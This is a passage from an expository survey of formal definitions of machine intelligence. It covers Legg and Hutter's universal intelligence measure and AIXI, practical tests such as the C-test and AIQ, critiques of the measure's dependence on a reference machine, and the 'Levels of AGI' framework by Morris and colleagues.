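The use of Occam's razor is the most contestable part of the formula. The razor is a rule about what to believe, and it doesn't by itself show that success in simpler environments should count for more. Some unequal weighting is unavoidable with infinitely many environments, but many weightings other than Legg and Hutter's would also give a finite total. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports judging decisions across a wide range of environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. *Realist and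 Pluralist Conceptions of Intelligence and Their Implications on AI Research* (2025) raises the more basic objection that any set of weights assumes that performances in different environments are comparable and add up to a single quantity, which people who believe in several distinct intelligences deny.

### AIXI and the ranking of sample agents

AIXI, which Hutter had described before the measure existed, is the agent with the highest possible score. It treats every computable environment as a hypothesis, with an initial weight of 2<sup>−K</sup>. After each round it adjusts these weights according to how well each hypothesis predicted what happened. It then considers every possible future under every hypothesis and takes the action with the highest expected total reward. Hutter proved that AIXI eventually performs optimally in any environment where a general agent can do so. No computer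 can run AIXI, because K is not computable, and the search through possible futures would take too long even if it were.

AIXI's top ranking is not independent evidence for the measure, because Legg and Hutter derived Υ from an ordering of agents that Hutter had built to reflect AIXI's equations. The rankings of simpler agents are a better check, because we have opinions about those agents that do not come from the theory.

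| Agent | How it chooses | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Random | Takes any action with equal probability | Every pattern |
| Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer | Plays chess | Everything except chess |
| Basic learner | Records which action paid best after each observation; takes that action 90% of the time and a random one otherwise | Patterns that depend on earlier rounds |
| Learner with more memory | Does the same, but takes the last two rounds into account | Rewards that require a sacrifice first |
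| Learner that looks ahead | Also estimates the next two rewards together | Longer plans |

Legg and Hutter rank the basic learner above both the random agent and Deep Blue, and each of the last two learners above the one before it. Two small environments show why. In the first, the agent gets a reward only when its action differs from its previous one. Alternating between "up" and "down" is enough, but the basic learner does not remember its last action. The second is a playground slide. Resting at the bottom gives a small reward, climbing gives none, and sliding down afterwards gives a much larger one. Over two rounds, climbing and sliding yields about five times as much reward as resting, but an agent that considers only the next reward stays at the bottom, apart from occasional random moves.

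These verdicts are sensible, and Deep Blue's low score gives a reason for the common view that chess was a poor sign of general intelligence. But Legg and Hutter argue for them informally. An agent with more memory can learn everything the basic learner can, but it may take longer because it has a larger table to fill. Since total reward is bounded, some of the reward may no longer be available by then. Legg and Hutter also admit that more complex agents are usually difficult to rank, and they do not know where a human would rank. People should do well in very simple environments, but much of the human brain specialises in processing input from our senses, so some learning programs might score nearly as well. Not knowing where humans rank makes the measure hard to check against the ordinary concept of general intelligence.

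### A behavioural definition that is not a test

Universal intelligence is a behavioural definition because the policy is the only feature of the agent that enters the formula. An agent that learns as it goes and one that looks up every action in a table get the same score if they would act alike after every history. Legg and Hutter accept this, and say in response to Block's lookup-table machine that they "simply do not care" whether an agent is clever and efficient or absurdly inefficient, provided that it succeeds in a wide range of environments.

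A finite lookup table could score highly even though the formula allows unlimited time. An agent's total score is finite, so nearly all of it comes from a limited number of rounds. A table could copy the agent's actions for those rounds, then repeat a single action forever, and lose almost none of the agent's score. In principle, a large enough table could come as close as we like to AIXI's score.

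Legg and Hutter reply similarly to Searle's Chinese room. Υ already measures understanding if it improves performance in some well-defined situation. Otherwise, understanding does not matter for their purpose of building powerful and flexible machines. They say the same about consciousness, emotion and free will, without denying that these exist. This is a reasonable statement of what engineers want, but their answer to Block, that the lookup table is useful, does not settle his question of whether it is intelligent. In Carnap's terms, they gave up some similarity to the ordinary concept to gain exactness and generality.

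They also leave computational efficiency out of the definition. They argue that if a rat had human powers of learning and problem-solving, we would not call it more intelligent than a human just because its brain was smaller. An agent does score higher for learning from few observations, since slow learners miss rewards, but its score does not depend on how much computation it needs.

Universal intelligence is not an operational definition, because no procedure yields the value of Υ. Kolmogorov complexity is not computable, and the formula also requires infinitely many environments with an unlimited number of rounds in each. Of the eleven proposals Legg and Hutter compare, they label only their own as purely a definition. They label the Turing test as a test and several others as something in between.

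Legg and Hutter defend this separation of definition from test by comparing intelligence with randomness. Mathematicians call an infinite sequence random if it has no significant regularity of any kind. Nobody can check for every regularity, so statisticians run a number of tests. If they defined randomness as passing those tests, someone could construct a regular sequence that passed them all, and it would count as random. Legg and Hutter conclude that researchers should define the concept as cleanly as possible and then improve the tests without changing the definition. This is a strong argument against operational definitions in general, since developers can prepare a program for any fixed exam.

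The definition applies even to systems that nobody has tested. It also means that a test result can be wrong, because any real test samples only some of the environments that count. For the same reason, a varied test is better evidence than a narrow one. The definition doesn't set a minimum score for AGI.

Some people at conferences told Legg and Hutter that their definition was obviously wrong but could not say why. Others said that it was obviously right and merely restated reinforcement learning. Legg and Hutter reply that nobody had combined the parts before, and that one still has to argue that an equation describes intelligence.

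A more technical criticism rests on the "no free lunch" theorem, which implies that no method beats any other when all problems count equally. The theorem does not apply to Legg and Hutter's measure, because it weights problems unequally. Another objection is that the universe might not be computable. Legg and Hutter reply that physicists know of no uncomputable law, and that a computable approximation would still be accurate in a huge range of situations.

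Legg and Hutter concede that people's pleasure and pain arise inside them rather than being supplied by the universe as rewards. Yet if an agent controlled its own rewards, it could give itself the maximum and do nothing else, which they compare to taking drugs. A more accurate framework would have a separate goal system that interprets the state of the world and rewards the agent, but for simplicity they treat this system as part of the environment.

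### The anytime test

Legg and Hutter suggested building a test by running an agent in a large sample of simulated environments, weighting the results by complexity, and replacing K with a computable alternative. One candidate was Levin's Kt, which adds the logarithm of a program's running time to its length, so that a short program no longer counts as simple if it takes an enormous time to run.

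José Hernández-Orallo and Neus Minaya-Collado had already published a test based on Kt, the C-test, in 1998. It asks people to continue series of letters. The series *a, d, g, j* has a complexity of 9 and continues with *m*. The series *a, a, z, c, y, e, x* has a complexity of 12 and continues with *g*, because it alternates between a sequence that skips every other letter (*a, c, e, g*) and one that runs backwards (*a, z, y, x*). People's scores correlated highly with their results on an ordinary IQ test. But a person taking the C-test only watches and predicts, and Legg and Hutter objected that success in the real world takes more than being "an insightful spectator".

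Hernández-Orallo and Dowe (2010), in *Measuring universal intelligence*, set out to design an interactive test. They found that sampling environments and cutting the interaction short would not be enough. By their rough estimate, about 16 environments of no more than 4 bits would carry some 95 per cent of the weight, which leaves 5 per cent for all the environments where something interesting might happen. They therefore made several changes:

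- **Complexity.** They replaced K with a version of Kt that adds the logarithm of the environment's longest response time to the length of its program. This makes complexity computable and penalises environments that keep the agent waiting.
- **Choice of environments.** The agent must always be able to affect its future rewards. This excludes environments that pay the same whatever it does, and those with a dead end.
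- **Rewards.** Rewards range from −1 to 1, and an agent that acts at random must average zero. The test averages rewards, because a running total of positive rewards would grow with the number of rounds even for a random agent. Legg and Hutter's limit on total reward had to go, since a limited total divided by an ever larger number of rounds shrinks towards zero.
- **Time.** The agent's speed affects its score, because otherwise an exhaustive search that took centuries could count as intelligent.

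The resulting test adapts to whoever takes it. It begins with the simplest environment and a time limit of one microsecond. After each environment, the time limit grows by half and the complexity rises or falls in proportion to the agent's reward. An agent that needs a second to act can first do so after 35 environments, which take about three seconds in all. No environment appears twice, so memorising earlier ones does not help. An agent that fails on purpose to return to easier environments receives negative rewards. The final score is the average reward over all the environments. The tester can stop at any moment and still have a rough estimate, which more time would improve, hence the name "anytime test".

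Hernández-Orallo and Dowe disagree with Legg and Hutter about how tests relate to definitions, as well as about practical details. They accept that a definition does not automatically provide a test, but claim that a general, well-founded and formal test does provide a definition. They offer several tests, some of which take the agent's speed into account while others ignore it. A slow but capable agent would do badly on the first kind and well on the second. They suggest using both kinds to find out whether an agent is slow or dull. This is good practice, but it treats the scores as evidence about two properties of the agent. Someone who took each test as the definition of intelligence would have to say that a slow but capable agent both is and isn't intelligent.

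They ran no experiment in 2010. The next year, Insa-Cabrera, Dowe and colleagues (2011), in *Comparing humans and AI agents*, gave a simplified version of the test to people and to Q-learning, an elementary algorithm that learns by trial and error which action brings the most reward in each situation. The environments had only 3, 6 or 9 states, with random connections between them. People did no better than the algorithm. If the test defined intelligence, Q-learning would be as intelligent as the people who took part. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, suspected that the result was due to the environments, since simple random structures suit algorithms better than people. Their explanation makes sense only if intelligence is something other than the test score.

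### Sampling programs at random

Legg and Veness built a test of their own that stays closer to the formula. They called its result the Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient, or AIQ. Measuring complexity directly was far too slow. For the C-test, finding the complexity of a single 15-symbol program had meant running more than two trillion programs. Legg and Veness avoided the problem by generating programs at random, one bit at a time. A program of *l* bits then turns up with probability 2<sup>−*l*</sup>, so short programs appear more often and the weighting takes care of itself. The estimate is a plain average of the rewards that the agent earns in *N* random programs:

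Υ̂(π) = (1/*N*) Σ V̂<sub>*p*</sub><sup>π</sup>

This measure differs slightly from the original. If several programs produce the same environment, they all add to its weight, and the tester never learns how complex any environment is.

The programs were in a modified version of BF, a minimal programming language with eight symbols. A random program may run forever, and there is no general way to tell in advance which ones will, so Legg and Veness allowed 1,000 steps of computation per round and discarded any program that needed more. About 90 per cent stayed within the limit. They also could not tell whether a program would keep its total reward below 1, so they dropped that condition, limited each reward to between −100 and 100, and fixed the number of rounds. They ran each program twice, the second time with the sign of every reward reversed, so that an agent that acts at random scores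 zero.

Legg and Veness tested most agents on 10,000 sampled programs. In trials of 100,000 rounds, the agents ranked in the order they expected. The random agent scored lowest, followed by an agent that tracks only the average reward of each action, then three versions of Q-learning, and finally MC-AIXI, which approximates AIXI with a limited model of the world and a limited search of possible futures. MC-AIXI scored higher when it searched more. In shorter trials it no longer ranked first, apparently because its more complex model takes longer to learn. The ranking can therefore depend on how long the test allows agents to learn, which the original formula leaves to each environment.

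Environments with programs shorter than five symbols were dull, and by about thirty symbols many seemed incomprehensible to Legg and Veness. They wrote that no empirical test can confirm that a test of intelligence is "correct", only that the theory behaves as expected in an approximate form. They judged the results by what they already believed about the agents, much as psychologists first judged Binet's scale by the opinions of schoolteachers. The results agreed with those beliefs, which counts in favour of AIQ, but the agents were few and mostly closely related, and no people took part.

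### Uses since 2025

Recent work uses universal intelligence more often as a point of reference than as a measurement. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) treats the Legg–Hutter score as a continuum on which AGI comes first, artificial superintelligence (ASI) lies further along, and AIXI is the end point. Because the scale has no natural breaks, the paper does not define exact thresholds for AGI and ASI. This use does not require calculating any scores, but it also does not establish whether a particular system is an AGI.

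*Watts-Per-Intelligence* (2025), which relates a system's intelligence to its energy use, adopts the formula, calls it practically uncomputable, and replaces it with a weighted sum of scores on a finite list of tasks. Such a sum is easy to calculate, but someone has to choose the tasks and weights, as with an IQ test. Legg and Hutter had introduced Kolmogorov complexity to avoid leaving that choice to people's culture and values.

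*Artificiality's First Exam* (Hernández-Orallo, 2026) reports the most substantial recent experiment, which gave twelve language models a new version of the C-test called C-test ONE. One possible item lists Italy, Slovenia, Croatia, Bosnia and Herzegovina, and Montenegro, and the model has to continue the list. The rule is "Mediterranean countries clockwise from Italy". The reference machine is itself a language model, so a rule is simple if it is short and natural in human language. Difficulty is again a form of Kt. It is the improbability, in bits, of the hint that the reference model needs to continue the list correctly, plus the logarithm of the amount of text that it generates on the way.

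A pipeline of AI models produced 151 items, of which 51 passed every check with the main reference model, Qwen3-14B. The checks included a search for rival rules of similar complexity that would continue the list differently. Across the twelve models tested, success fell as difficulty rose, with a correlation of −0.79. The abilities estimated from the test correlated at 0.76 with an existing index of AI capability for the ten models that appear in both. According to the fitted curve, GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest model tested, solves fewer than a third of items beyond about 190 bits. The hardest item had 380 bits. A small model can therefore help to set and check questions that are too hard for much stronger models.

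The change of reference machine matters more to the question of definition than the scores do. Legg and Hutter wanted a measure independent of any species or culture, whereas C-test ONE's definition of simplicity deliberately includes human language and knowledge. Hernández-Orallo acknowledges that the test is biased towards English and Western culture. It is also still passive, since nothing the test-taker does changes what comes next, and he suggests small games as a possible next step.

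## How universal intelligence depends on the reference machine

Legg and Hutter's formula gives an environment less weight the longer its shortest program is. The length of that program depends on the computer that runs it, so someone has to choose a reference machine before the formula can yield a score. That choice can change which of two agents scores higher.

Suppose only three environments exist, and on machine 1 their complexities are 2, 5 and 8 bits, which gives weights of 1/4, 1/32 and 1/256. Agent A does well in the first environment and badly in the other two. Agent B is mediocre in the first and excellent in the others. On machine 2, the environments' complexities are 8, 5 and 2 bits.

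| | First environment | Second environment | Third environment | Score on machine 1 | Score on machine 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on machine 1 | 1/4 | 1/32 | 1/256 | | |
| Weight on machine 2 | 1/256 | 1/32 | 1/4 | | |
| Agent A's reward | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.229 | 0.032 |
| Agent B's reward | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.157 | 0.255 |

Agent A wins on machine 1 and agent B wins by eight to one on machine 2, although neither agent's behaviour changes. Both machines are universal, meaning that each can run every program the other can, and nothing in the formula favours either machine. Unlike a switch from metres to feet, a change of reference machine can reverse a comparison, so the measure has difficulty meeting the requirement that a definition's results should not depend on arbitrary choices.

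### Why compression and prediction survive the change

Mathematicians who use Kolmogorov complexity have good reason not to worry much about which universal machine they choose, because any universal machine can simulate any other when given a suitable translation program. If the translation program is *c* bits long, changing machines raises no object's complexity by more than *c* bits, and *c* is the same for every object. Legg and Hutter cite this result, the invariance theorem, as the reason K is nearly independent of the machine, and add that *c* is small for reasonable machines.

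The theorem is enough for data compression. If the translator takes 1,000 bits and a file's shortest description is a billion bits long, changing the reference machine lengthens that description by at most one part in a million.

The choice of reference machine matters almost as little for prediction. Ray Solomonoff's method for predicting a sequence considers every program that might be producing it and gives shorter programs more weight. If the sequence follows a fixed rule, the number of wrong predictions cannot exceed a multiple of the sequence's complexity, so a poor choice of machine adds only a limited number of mistakes. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) acknowledges that for a short sequence, there is always a machine that predicts any given continuation. As the sequence gets longer, the predictions come to depend on the data rather than the machine. According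 to *Realism about the external world* (2026), theorists in this field prove only theorems that hold for every universal machine.

Universal intelligence has neither protection. The formula weights each environment by 2<sup>−K</sup>, so a difference of *c* bits in program length changes the weight by a factor of 2<sup>*c*</sup>. With a translator of 1,000 bits, that factor can be about 10<sup>301</sup>, which is too large to usefully limit the difference between scores that lie between 0 and 1. In the example, the two machines differ by at most 6 bits on any environment, and that was enough to change the result. The score is a single sum, so no new data arrive to correct a bad choice of machine. Most of the weight in that sum lies on the shortest programs, where a difference of a few bits is as large as the complexities themselves.

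### One environment can decide the score

Legg and Hutter admitted in 2007 that changing the reference machine can change the relative intelligence of agents. Hibbard (2009) showed in *Distribution of Environments in Formal Measures of Intelligence* that, for any environment you choose, there is a universal machine on which an agent's score is half its performance in that environment, plus an amount as small as you like.

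The machine runs the chosen environment when it reads the one-bit program "1", which gives that environment a weight of 1/2. If a program starts with between one and *n* zeros followed by a 1, the machine never halts. If it starts with *n* + 1 zeros, the machine ignores them and runs the rest as an ordinary machine would. The machine is therefore still universal, but the program for every other environment starts with at least *n* + 1 extra bits. With *n* = 10, the weights of all the other environments add up to less than a thousandth.

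Legg and Hutter ranked Deep Blue below a very simple learning program, but if the chosen environment is chess, Deep Blue gets nearly the highest score possible.

*Intelligence via ultrafilters* (Alexander, 2019) shows that, for any agent and any single environment that involves no chance, a second agent can earn exactly the same reward by reciting the first agent's actions from a list and ignoring everything it observes. On a machine of Hibbard's kind, even an agent that ignores its observations could therefore score very close to the maximum.

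AIXI is guaranteed the highest possible score only on the reference machine used to define it. In a longer version of the paper, Hibbard describes an environment that contains a table of AIXI's first *n* moves. It gives AIXI no reward for those moves and gives a rival the maximum reward for different ones. If most of the reward is available in those rounds, the rival can score higher than AIXI on a machine that gives this environment a high weight.

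### The dogmatic prior

AIXI uses the same weights as the measure, but as its initial beliefs about which environment it is in. Statisticians call such beliefs a prior. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, worked out how badly AIXI can behave if its prior comes from an unlucky choice of machine. Their "dogmatic prior" makes it follow almost any rule, and they build it like this:

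1. Choose any policy that a computer can carry out, such as always pressing the left-hand button.
2. Imagine an environment that behaves like the usual mixture of all environments as long as the agent keeps to the policy. The first time the agent departs from it, it goes to "hell", where every reward is zero for ever.
3. Give this environment a weight of 1/2. Share a much smaller weight, ε/2, among all the environments in their usual proportions. Every environment still has some weight, so this is a legitimate universal prior.
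4. Let AIXI decide. With ε = 0.01, it believes at odds of 100 to 1 that disobedience leads to hell. On a scale where the best possible future is worth 1, disobedience is then worth less than 0.01, however well it might turn out otherwise. AIXI obeys as long as obedience promises more than that.

As long as AIXI obeys, the threatening environment and the usual mixture produce exactly the same observations, so experience gives it no evidence against the threat. Disobeying once would show whether the threat is real, but AIXI doesn't do so because its expected loss is too large.

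Solomonoff's predictor never gets stuck like this, because it sees the next symbol whatever it guessed, whereas an agent sees only the results of the actions it took. If AIXI earns rewards for predicting bits, and the chosen policy gets every third bit right, a dogmatic AIXI will also get a third of them right, fewer than the half it could expect from guessing at random.

The choice of reference machine drastically affects intelligence scores. The agent and the measure each need a reference machine, and Leike and Hutter changed one at a time.

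- **A different machine for AIXI.** A dogmatic prior can make AIXI follow a terrible policy. Its score on the original measure is then as close as one likes to the lowest possible.
- **A different machine for the measure.** Suppose AIXI's first action leads to hell and any other first action leads to "heaven", where every reward is the maximum. If this environment has 99.9 per cent of the weight, AIXI scores at most 0.001. An agent that always starts with another action scores at least 0.999.
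- **A machine for any policy.** For every policy that a computer can carry out, there is a machine on which its score is almost the highest possible. This includes the policy of doing nothing.

For an agent with a fixed lifetime, there is a reference machine on which all policies are equally intelligent. It randomly scrambles the agent's actions before the environment receives them, so the agent's choices make no difference on average.

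Hutter, who invented AIXI and helped to invent the measure, also co-wrote the strongest critique of both. The paper concludes that AIXI is "a relative theory of intelligence", which depends on the choice of reference machine.

No one would choose these machines on purpose, but excluding them requires a rule for telling natural machines from unnatural ones. One possible rule is that a machine is natural if short programs can translate to and from some familiar machine. Leike and Hutter argue that this only moves the problem to the choice of the familiar machine.

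By their own figures, the rule would not even exclude every dogmatic machine. With ε = 0.01, the dogmatic machine can imitate the ordinary one with a 7-bit translator. For the ordinary machine to imitate the dogmatic one, the translator mainly has to describe the ordinary machine and the chosen policy, and a policy such as "always press the left-hand button" has a short description.

### Simple environments and free computation

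The remaining objections would apply even if everyone agreed on a machine. Alexander points out that almost all environments have a complexity above 100 bits, yet an agent's score depends almost entirely on the environments at or below 100. This is odd for a measure of *general* intelligence. If a game of Go against a good opponent takes 1,000 bits to describe, for example, the scores of the best and worst Go players in the world could differ by no more than about 10<sup>−301</sup> because of Go.

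Legg and Hutter defend giving shorter programs more weight by appealing to Occam's razor. Hibbard replied that this makes sense when the programs are possible explanations of a sequence, but in an intelligence test they are the problems to be solved. Longer programs pose harder problems, which should arguably count for more. He also acknowledged that if infinitely many environments share a finite total weight, the weights must eventually shrink towards zero, so weight cannot keep increasing with difficulty.

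This objection makes the choice of reference machine matter more, because the machine determines which environments fall below 100 bits. If *n* is 100 in Hibbard's construction, only one environment does.

The measure also ignores how much computation an agent needs. Legg and Hutter defended this again when they discussed a rival definition by W. D. Smith, which admits only problems that a computer can solve reasonably fast. They argued that if a breakthrough let agents solve harder problems too, those agents would be more intelligent. They surely would be, but this only justifies including harder problems, not ignoring how long an agent spends on them.

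Hibbard thought the definition of intelligence should include limited resources, and noted an estimate that the universe can hold no more than 10<sup>90</sup> bits. That limit rules out AIXI, the agent with the highest score on Legg and Hutter's scale.

Levin's Kt is a partial remedy because it counts the running time of the environment's program, not the agent's. The invariance theorem is also weaker for Kt, holding only between machines that can simulate each other with at most a constant-factor slowdown. *Watts-Per-Intelligence* goes further by assigning a level of intelligence to an algorithm and its hardware together, so the same program can be more intelligent on a better computer.

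### The search for a natural machine

Legg and Hutter hoped to avoid freak cases by limiting the complexity of the reference machine itself, for example the number of its internal states and symbols. They expected that switching between simple machines would matter little for highly intelligent agents. Legg and Veness later found some support for this, which they described as one data point. BF, the language that had ranked their agents as they expected, was the first and only reference machine they tried, and minor modifications to it made no real difference. Hibbard preferred an ordinary programming language with built-in arithmetic, since we describe the physical world largely in numbers.

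These are reasonable ways to build a test, but they are weaker as a defence of the definition, because the main evidence that BF is a good choice is that it gives the rankings we expected. If we choose the machine to fit our opinions about intelligence, we cannot also use the formula to explain why those opinions are right.

*Stationary Algorithmic Probability* (Müller, 2010) looks for a purely mathematical criterion for choosing the reference machine. It starts with a string of a million random bits. On a natural machine, a random program outputs this string with probability of about 2<sup>−1,000,000</sup>. But another machine could print the string when it reads "0", and imitate the natural machine when it reads "1" followed by a program. On that machine, the probability is more than a half.

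Müller noticed that the bad machine needs only one bit to imitate the good one, but the good one needs the whole million-bit string to imitate the bad one. Unnatural machines seem to be harder to imitate. He therefore imagined a random walk among all universal machines, in which each machine reads random bits and turns into whichever machine those bits make it imitate. If the walk settled into a stable pattern, the share of time it spent at each machine would measure how natural that machine is.

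The walk between machines does not settle. Müller constructed an endless series of machines, each of which almost always turns into the next, so the walk can follow the series and never return. He compares these machines to a computer virus.

Müller also found a deeper reason why the attempt to remove the dependence on a machine failed. A physicist can encode the state of a gas by listing positions before velocities or velocities before positions, and the two codes can give the same state different complexities. Every machine has infinitely many counterparts that differ from it only in this kind of relabelling. A method that favours none of them must give them all equal probability, but probabilities can't add up to more than 1, so each would have to be zero. Restricted sets of machines do have a stable pattern, but someone has to choose the set. Müller concludes that every attempt to get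 rid of the machine completely must fail.

Averaging over all the machines instead, with weights of one's own choosing, still amounts to choosing a single machine. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (Young, 2026) proved that any such average is equivalent to the prior of one universal machine. The paper models how a system learns from a set of training examples. As examples come in, the average shifts towards the machines that predicted them well, and its mean excess error falls to zero as the set grows. This is a good solution for a predictor, because the data determine the weighting.

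Training data may not correct an agent's dogmatic prior. *From AGI to ASI* states that AIXI, once it has taken in all the training data, will eventually outperform specialised algorithms as the set of benchmarks broadens. Data that recorded plenty of unpunished disobedience would refute the dogmatic prior described above. But Leike and Hutter's construction also works if the threat begins only after the data end, in which case the data provide no evidence against it.

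The most practical proposal so far is Hernández-Orallo's C-test ONE, which uses a language model as its reference machine. On a bare computer, the series "William I, William II, Henry I" has no short program, because the program has to spell out the names. A language model can produce the series from the phrase "the kings and queens of England".

The test's check for rival rules also helps because, as Legg and Hutter noted, such a check makes a test less sensitive to the reference machine. The original C-test had the same check. It excluded *a, b, b, c, c* because two rules fit the sequence but continue it differently. "The *n*th letter *n* times" continues with *c*, while "one *a*, then each letter twice" continues with *d*.

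This gives us a definite machine and a stated reason for choosing it, which universal intelligence lacked before. But the test is passive, and the choice of machine already mattered least for passive problems. The example of the English kings also shows that the difficulty is not confined to bizarre machines, since BF and a language model are both sensible choices but differ widely in what counts as simple.

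### Restricting the environments

Another response is to keep the weighted sum but admit fewer environments. Hibbard proposed using only environments whose number of internal states falls between a lower and an upper limit. The lower limit prevents a few tiny environments from dominating the score. The upper limit makes the number of environments finite, so the weights no longer have to shrink as complexity grows, and complex environments can count for more than simple ones.

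Hibbard then proved that equal weights would make the measure useless. If all environments of the same size count equally, and none ever returns to an earlier state, every agent gets the same score, the average of the possible rewards. Past experience in such a collection does not help an agent predict what comes next, so learning does not raise its score. Hibbard therefore went back to weighting environments by their length in an ordinary programming language. His limits stop simple environments from dominating the score, but someone still has to choose the language, along with two more numbers.

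Leike and Hutter mention a restriction that does overcome the dogmatic prior. It allows only environments in which an agent can always return to any situation it has left, so no mistake is permanent. In these environments, an agent that reasons like AIXI ends up performing optimally from any prior, provided it looks further and further ahead as time passes. However, the intelligence measure's weights still depend on the reference machine. The restriction also excludes every situation in which a mistake can be fatal, and avoiding fatal mistakes is a large part of what people use their intelligence for.

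### Accepting a relative measure

Theorists of prediction can deal with the problem strictly by accepting only results that hold on every machine. *Realism about the external world* applies this rule to predictions. If the same rule were applied to intelligence, one agent would count as more intelligent than another only if it scored higher on every machine.

If an agent had to score higher than another on every reference machine to count as more intelligent, no agent would be more intelligent than any other. If two agents ever act differently, some environment leads up to the point where they first do so and then rewards only the second agent's choice. Leike and Hutter use such environments to prove that no agent does at least as well as another in every environment and better in at least one. Hibbard's construction gives a reference machine on which one such environment decides the score,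 so the second agent scores higher there.

The remaining option is to name the reference machine and accept that a score means "intelligence relative to this machine". A relative quantity can be legitimate. A passenger's speed, for example, depends on whether we measure it against the train or the ground, and physicists have an exact rule for converting between the two. The closest equivalent for universal intelligence is the invariance theorem, but it allows the order of two agents to change when the reference machine changes.

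Alexander accepts a relative measure. Instead of giving agents numerical scores, he compares them by an election in which each environment counts as a vote for the agent that earns more reward in it. A theorem by the economist Kenneth Arrow implies that, with finitely many voters, any voting system that meets some modest conditions must let one voter dictate the result. Other systems meet those conditions when there are infinitely many voters, and under them no finite group of environments can decide an election, so a handful of simple environments cannot dominate.

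Alexander also proved results about his comparisons that nobody has proved about Legg and Hutter's. For example, under one way of combining two agents into a team, better members always make a better team. But an "electorate" consists of a list of environments and a rule for which groups of them win, and different electorates can rank the same two agents differently. Logicians have proved that nobody can write down a concrete example of a rule that avoids a dictator. Alexander thinks that if a concept depends on arbitrary choices, a philosopher should leave them open in the definition. He also thinks different electorates may measure different kinds of intelligence.

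This position is honest, but it means that the continuum of scores in *From AGI to ASI* exists only once someone has fixed the reference machine. On some machines the scores aren't even continuous. In Leike and Hutter's heaven and hell example, every agent that chooses its first action deterministically scores either at most 0.001 or at least 0.999. Anyone who says that a system has passed the human level on this scale has to specify the machine, just as Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind have to specify which tasks count before they can assign a system to one of their levels of AGI.

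## Levels of AGI by Morris and colleagues

Legg later helped write a proposal that compares AI systems with people instead of relying on programs and reference machines. *Position* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2024), better known as "Levels of AGI", rates a system by how wide a range of tasks it can do and how well it does them. The eight authors, all at Google DeepMind, first released the paper in 2023, published it at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2024 and revised it in September 2025.

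Morris and colleagues wanted a common vocabulary for comparing models, assessing risks and measuring progress in the field. They reviewed nine earlier proposals, from Turing's game to Mustafa Suleyman's idea of testing whether an AI can turn $100,000 into $1 million in a few months. From these they drew six principles they think any definition of AGI should meet.

### The six principles

1. **Capabilities, not processes.** A definition should concern what a system can accomplish, whatever mechanism it uses. What a machine can do is easier to measure than whether it thinks, and matters more for its effects.
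2. **Generality and performance.** Breadth is not enough. Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig had argued in 2023 that leading language models were already AGIs because they could handle so many topics, tasks and languages. Morris and her co-authors reply that a model that can write code or do mathematics, but not reliably, isn't yet good enough.
3. **Cognitive and metacognitive tasks, but not physical ones.** Robots lag behind other AI, and most definitions do not require a body. Physical skills make a system more general, but an AGI can lack them. It cannot lack metacognitive abilities, such as learning new tasks and knowing when to ask for help.
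4. **Potential, not deployment.** A system that could replace workers counts even if nobody has put it to work, because legal, social and ethical concerns may keep people from using it.
5. **Ecological validity.** Test tasks should resemble things that people value in real life, including socially and artistically. Tests that are easy to automate may miss these skills.
6. **A path, not a single endpoint.** Standard levels of driving automation made it easier to discuss policy and progress on self-driving cars. Levels of AGI could do the same, each with its own tests and risks.

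Most of these reasons concern what makes a definition useful to researchers and policymakers, and few of them concern what general intelligence is.

### The grid

The second and sixth principles lead to a grid. Its rows are levels of performance, or how well a system does a task compared with people. Its two columns separate systems by generality, the range of tasks on which they reach a given performance. A system's level is the minimum it achieves on most tasks. A Competent AGI therefore does at least as well as the median skilled adult on most cognitive tasks, and may do much better on some. Level 4 was called "Virtuoso" until the 2025 revision.

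| Level | Performance | Narrow systems, as rated in 2023 | General systems, as rated in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | | Calculator software | Amazon Mechanical Turk, where people do small online jobs |
| 1: Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled human | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2, Gemini |
| 2: Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa, IBM's Watson | None |
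| 3: Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly, the image generator DALL-E 2 | None |
| 4: Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | None |
| 5: Superhuman | Better than every human | Stockfish (chess), AlphaFold (protein shapes) | None; this would be artificial superintelligence |

The paper's ratings are now out of date. In September 2023, Morris and colleagues rated the best language models Competent at short essays and simple code but only Emerging at most tasks, including mathematics. Three years later, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 per cent on Tier 4 of FrontierMath, a very hard mathematics benchmark, according to AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026). The society lists the levels among the frameworks for judging Astra, but notes that no empirical test for AGI is generally accepted.

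The grid has made some arguments about AGI easier to settle, because people who disagree about whether AGI has arrived may have different levels in mind. For example, Agüera y Arcas and Norvig's definition matches Emerging AGI, while OpenAI's economic definition is closer to Exceptional AGI. Autonomy has a separate scale, so a system can count as AGI without acting on its own, and its owners could choose to use it only as a consultant.

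From level 2 upwards, the percentiles compare a system only with adults who have the relevant skill. Its English writing, for example, is compared only with that of people who are literate and fluent in English. This prevents a system from scoring well just because most people have never learned the skill, but few individuals would meet the standard it sets. An ordinary adult cannot program, keep a company's accounts or translate from Finnish. If the list contained many such tasks, that person would be unskilled at most of them and would rate no higher than Emerging, the same level as ChatGPT in 2023. Yet people are our standard example of general intelligence, and Morris and colleagues call individual humans generally intelligent.

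Morris and colleagues also leave open whether the people a system is compared with may use tools. They would judge whether a self-driving car is safe enough by comparing it with a driver who has modern safety aids, since that is the realistic alternative. But if people may use AI, their median performance rises as AI improves, and a system could fall from Competent to Emerging without changing.

The fourth and fifth principles can also conflict. Morris and colleagues rate DALL-E 2 as Expert because it draws better than most people, but suggest that it may be only Competent in practice, since most users do not know how to prompt it well. They conclude that a benchmark should approximate performance in actual use. But the principle of potential implies that the rating should reflect what the system can do when prompted well.

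### What the first principle excludes

Under the first principle, an AGI need not think or understand as people do, be conscious, or have feelings. Morris and colleagues argue that nobody could in practice apply a definition that required consciousness, because scientists have no agreed method for telling whether a machine is conscious. Unlike Gubrud, they do not require an AGI to have the complexity of a brain, because today's language models succeed without learning as humans do.

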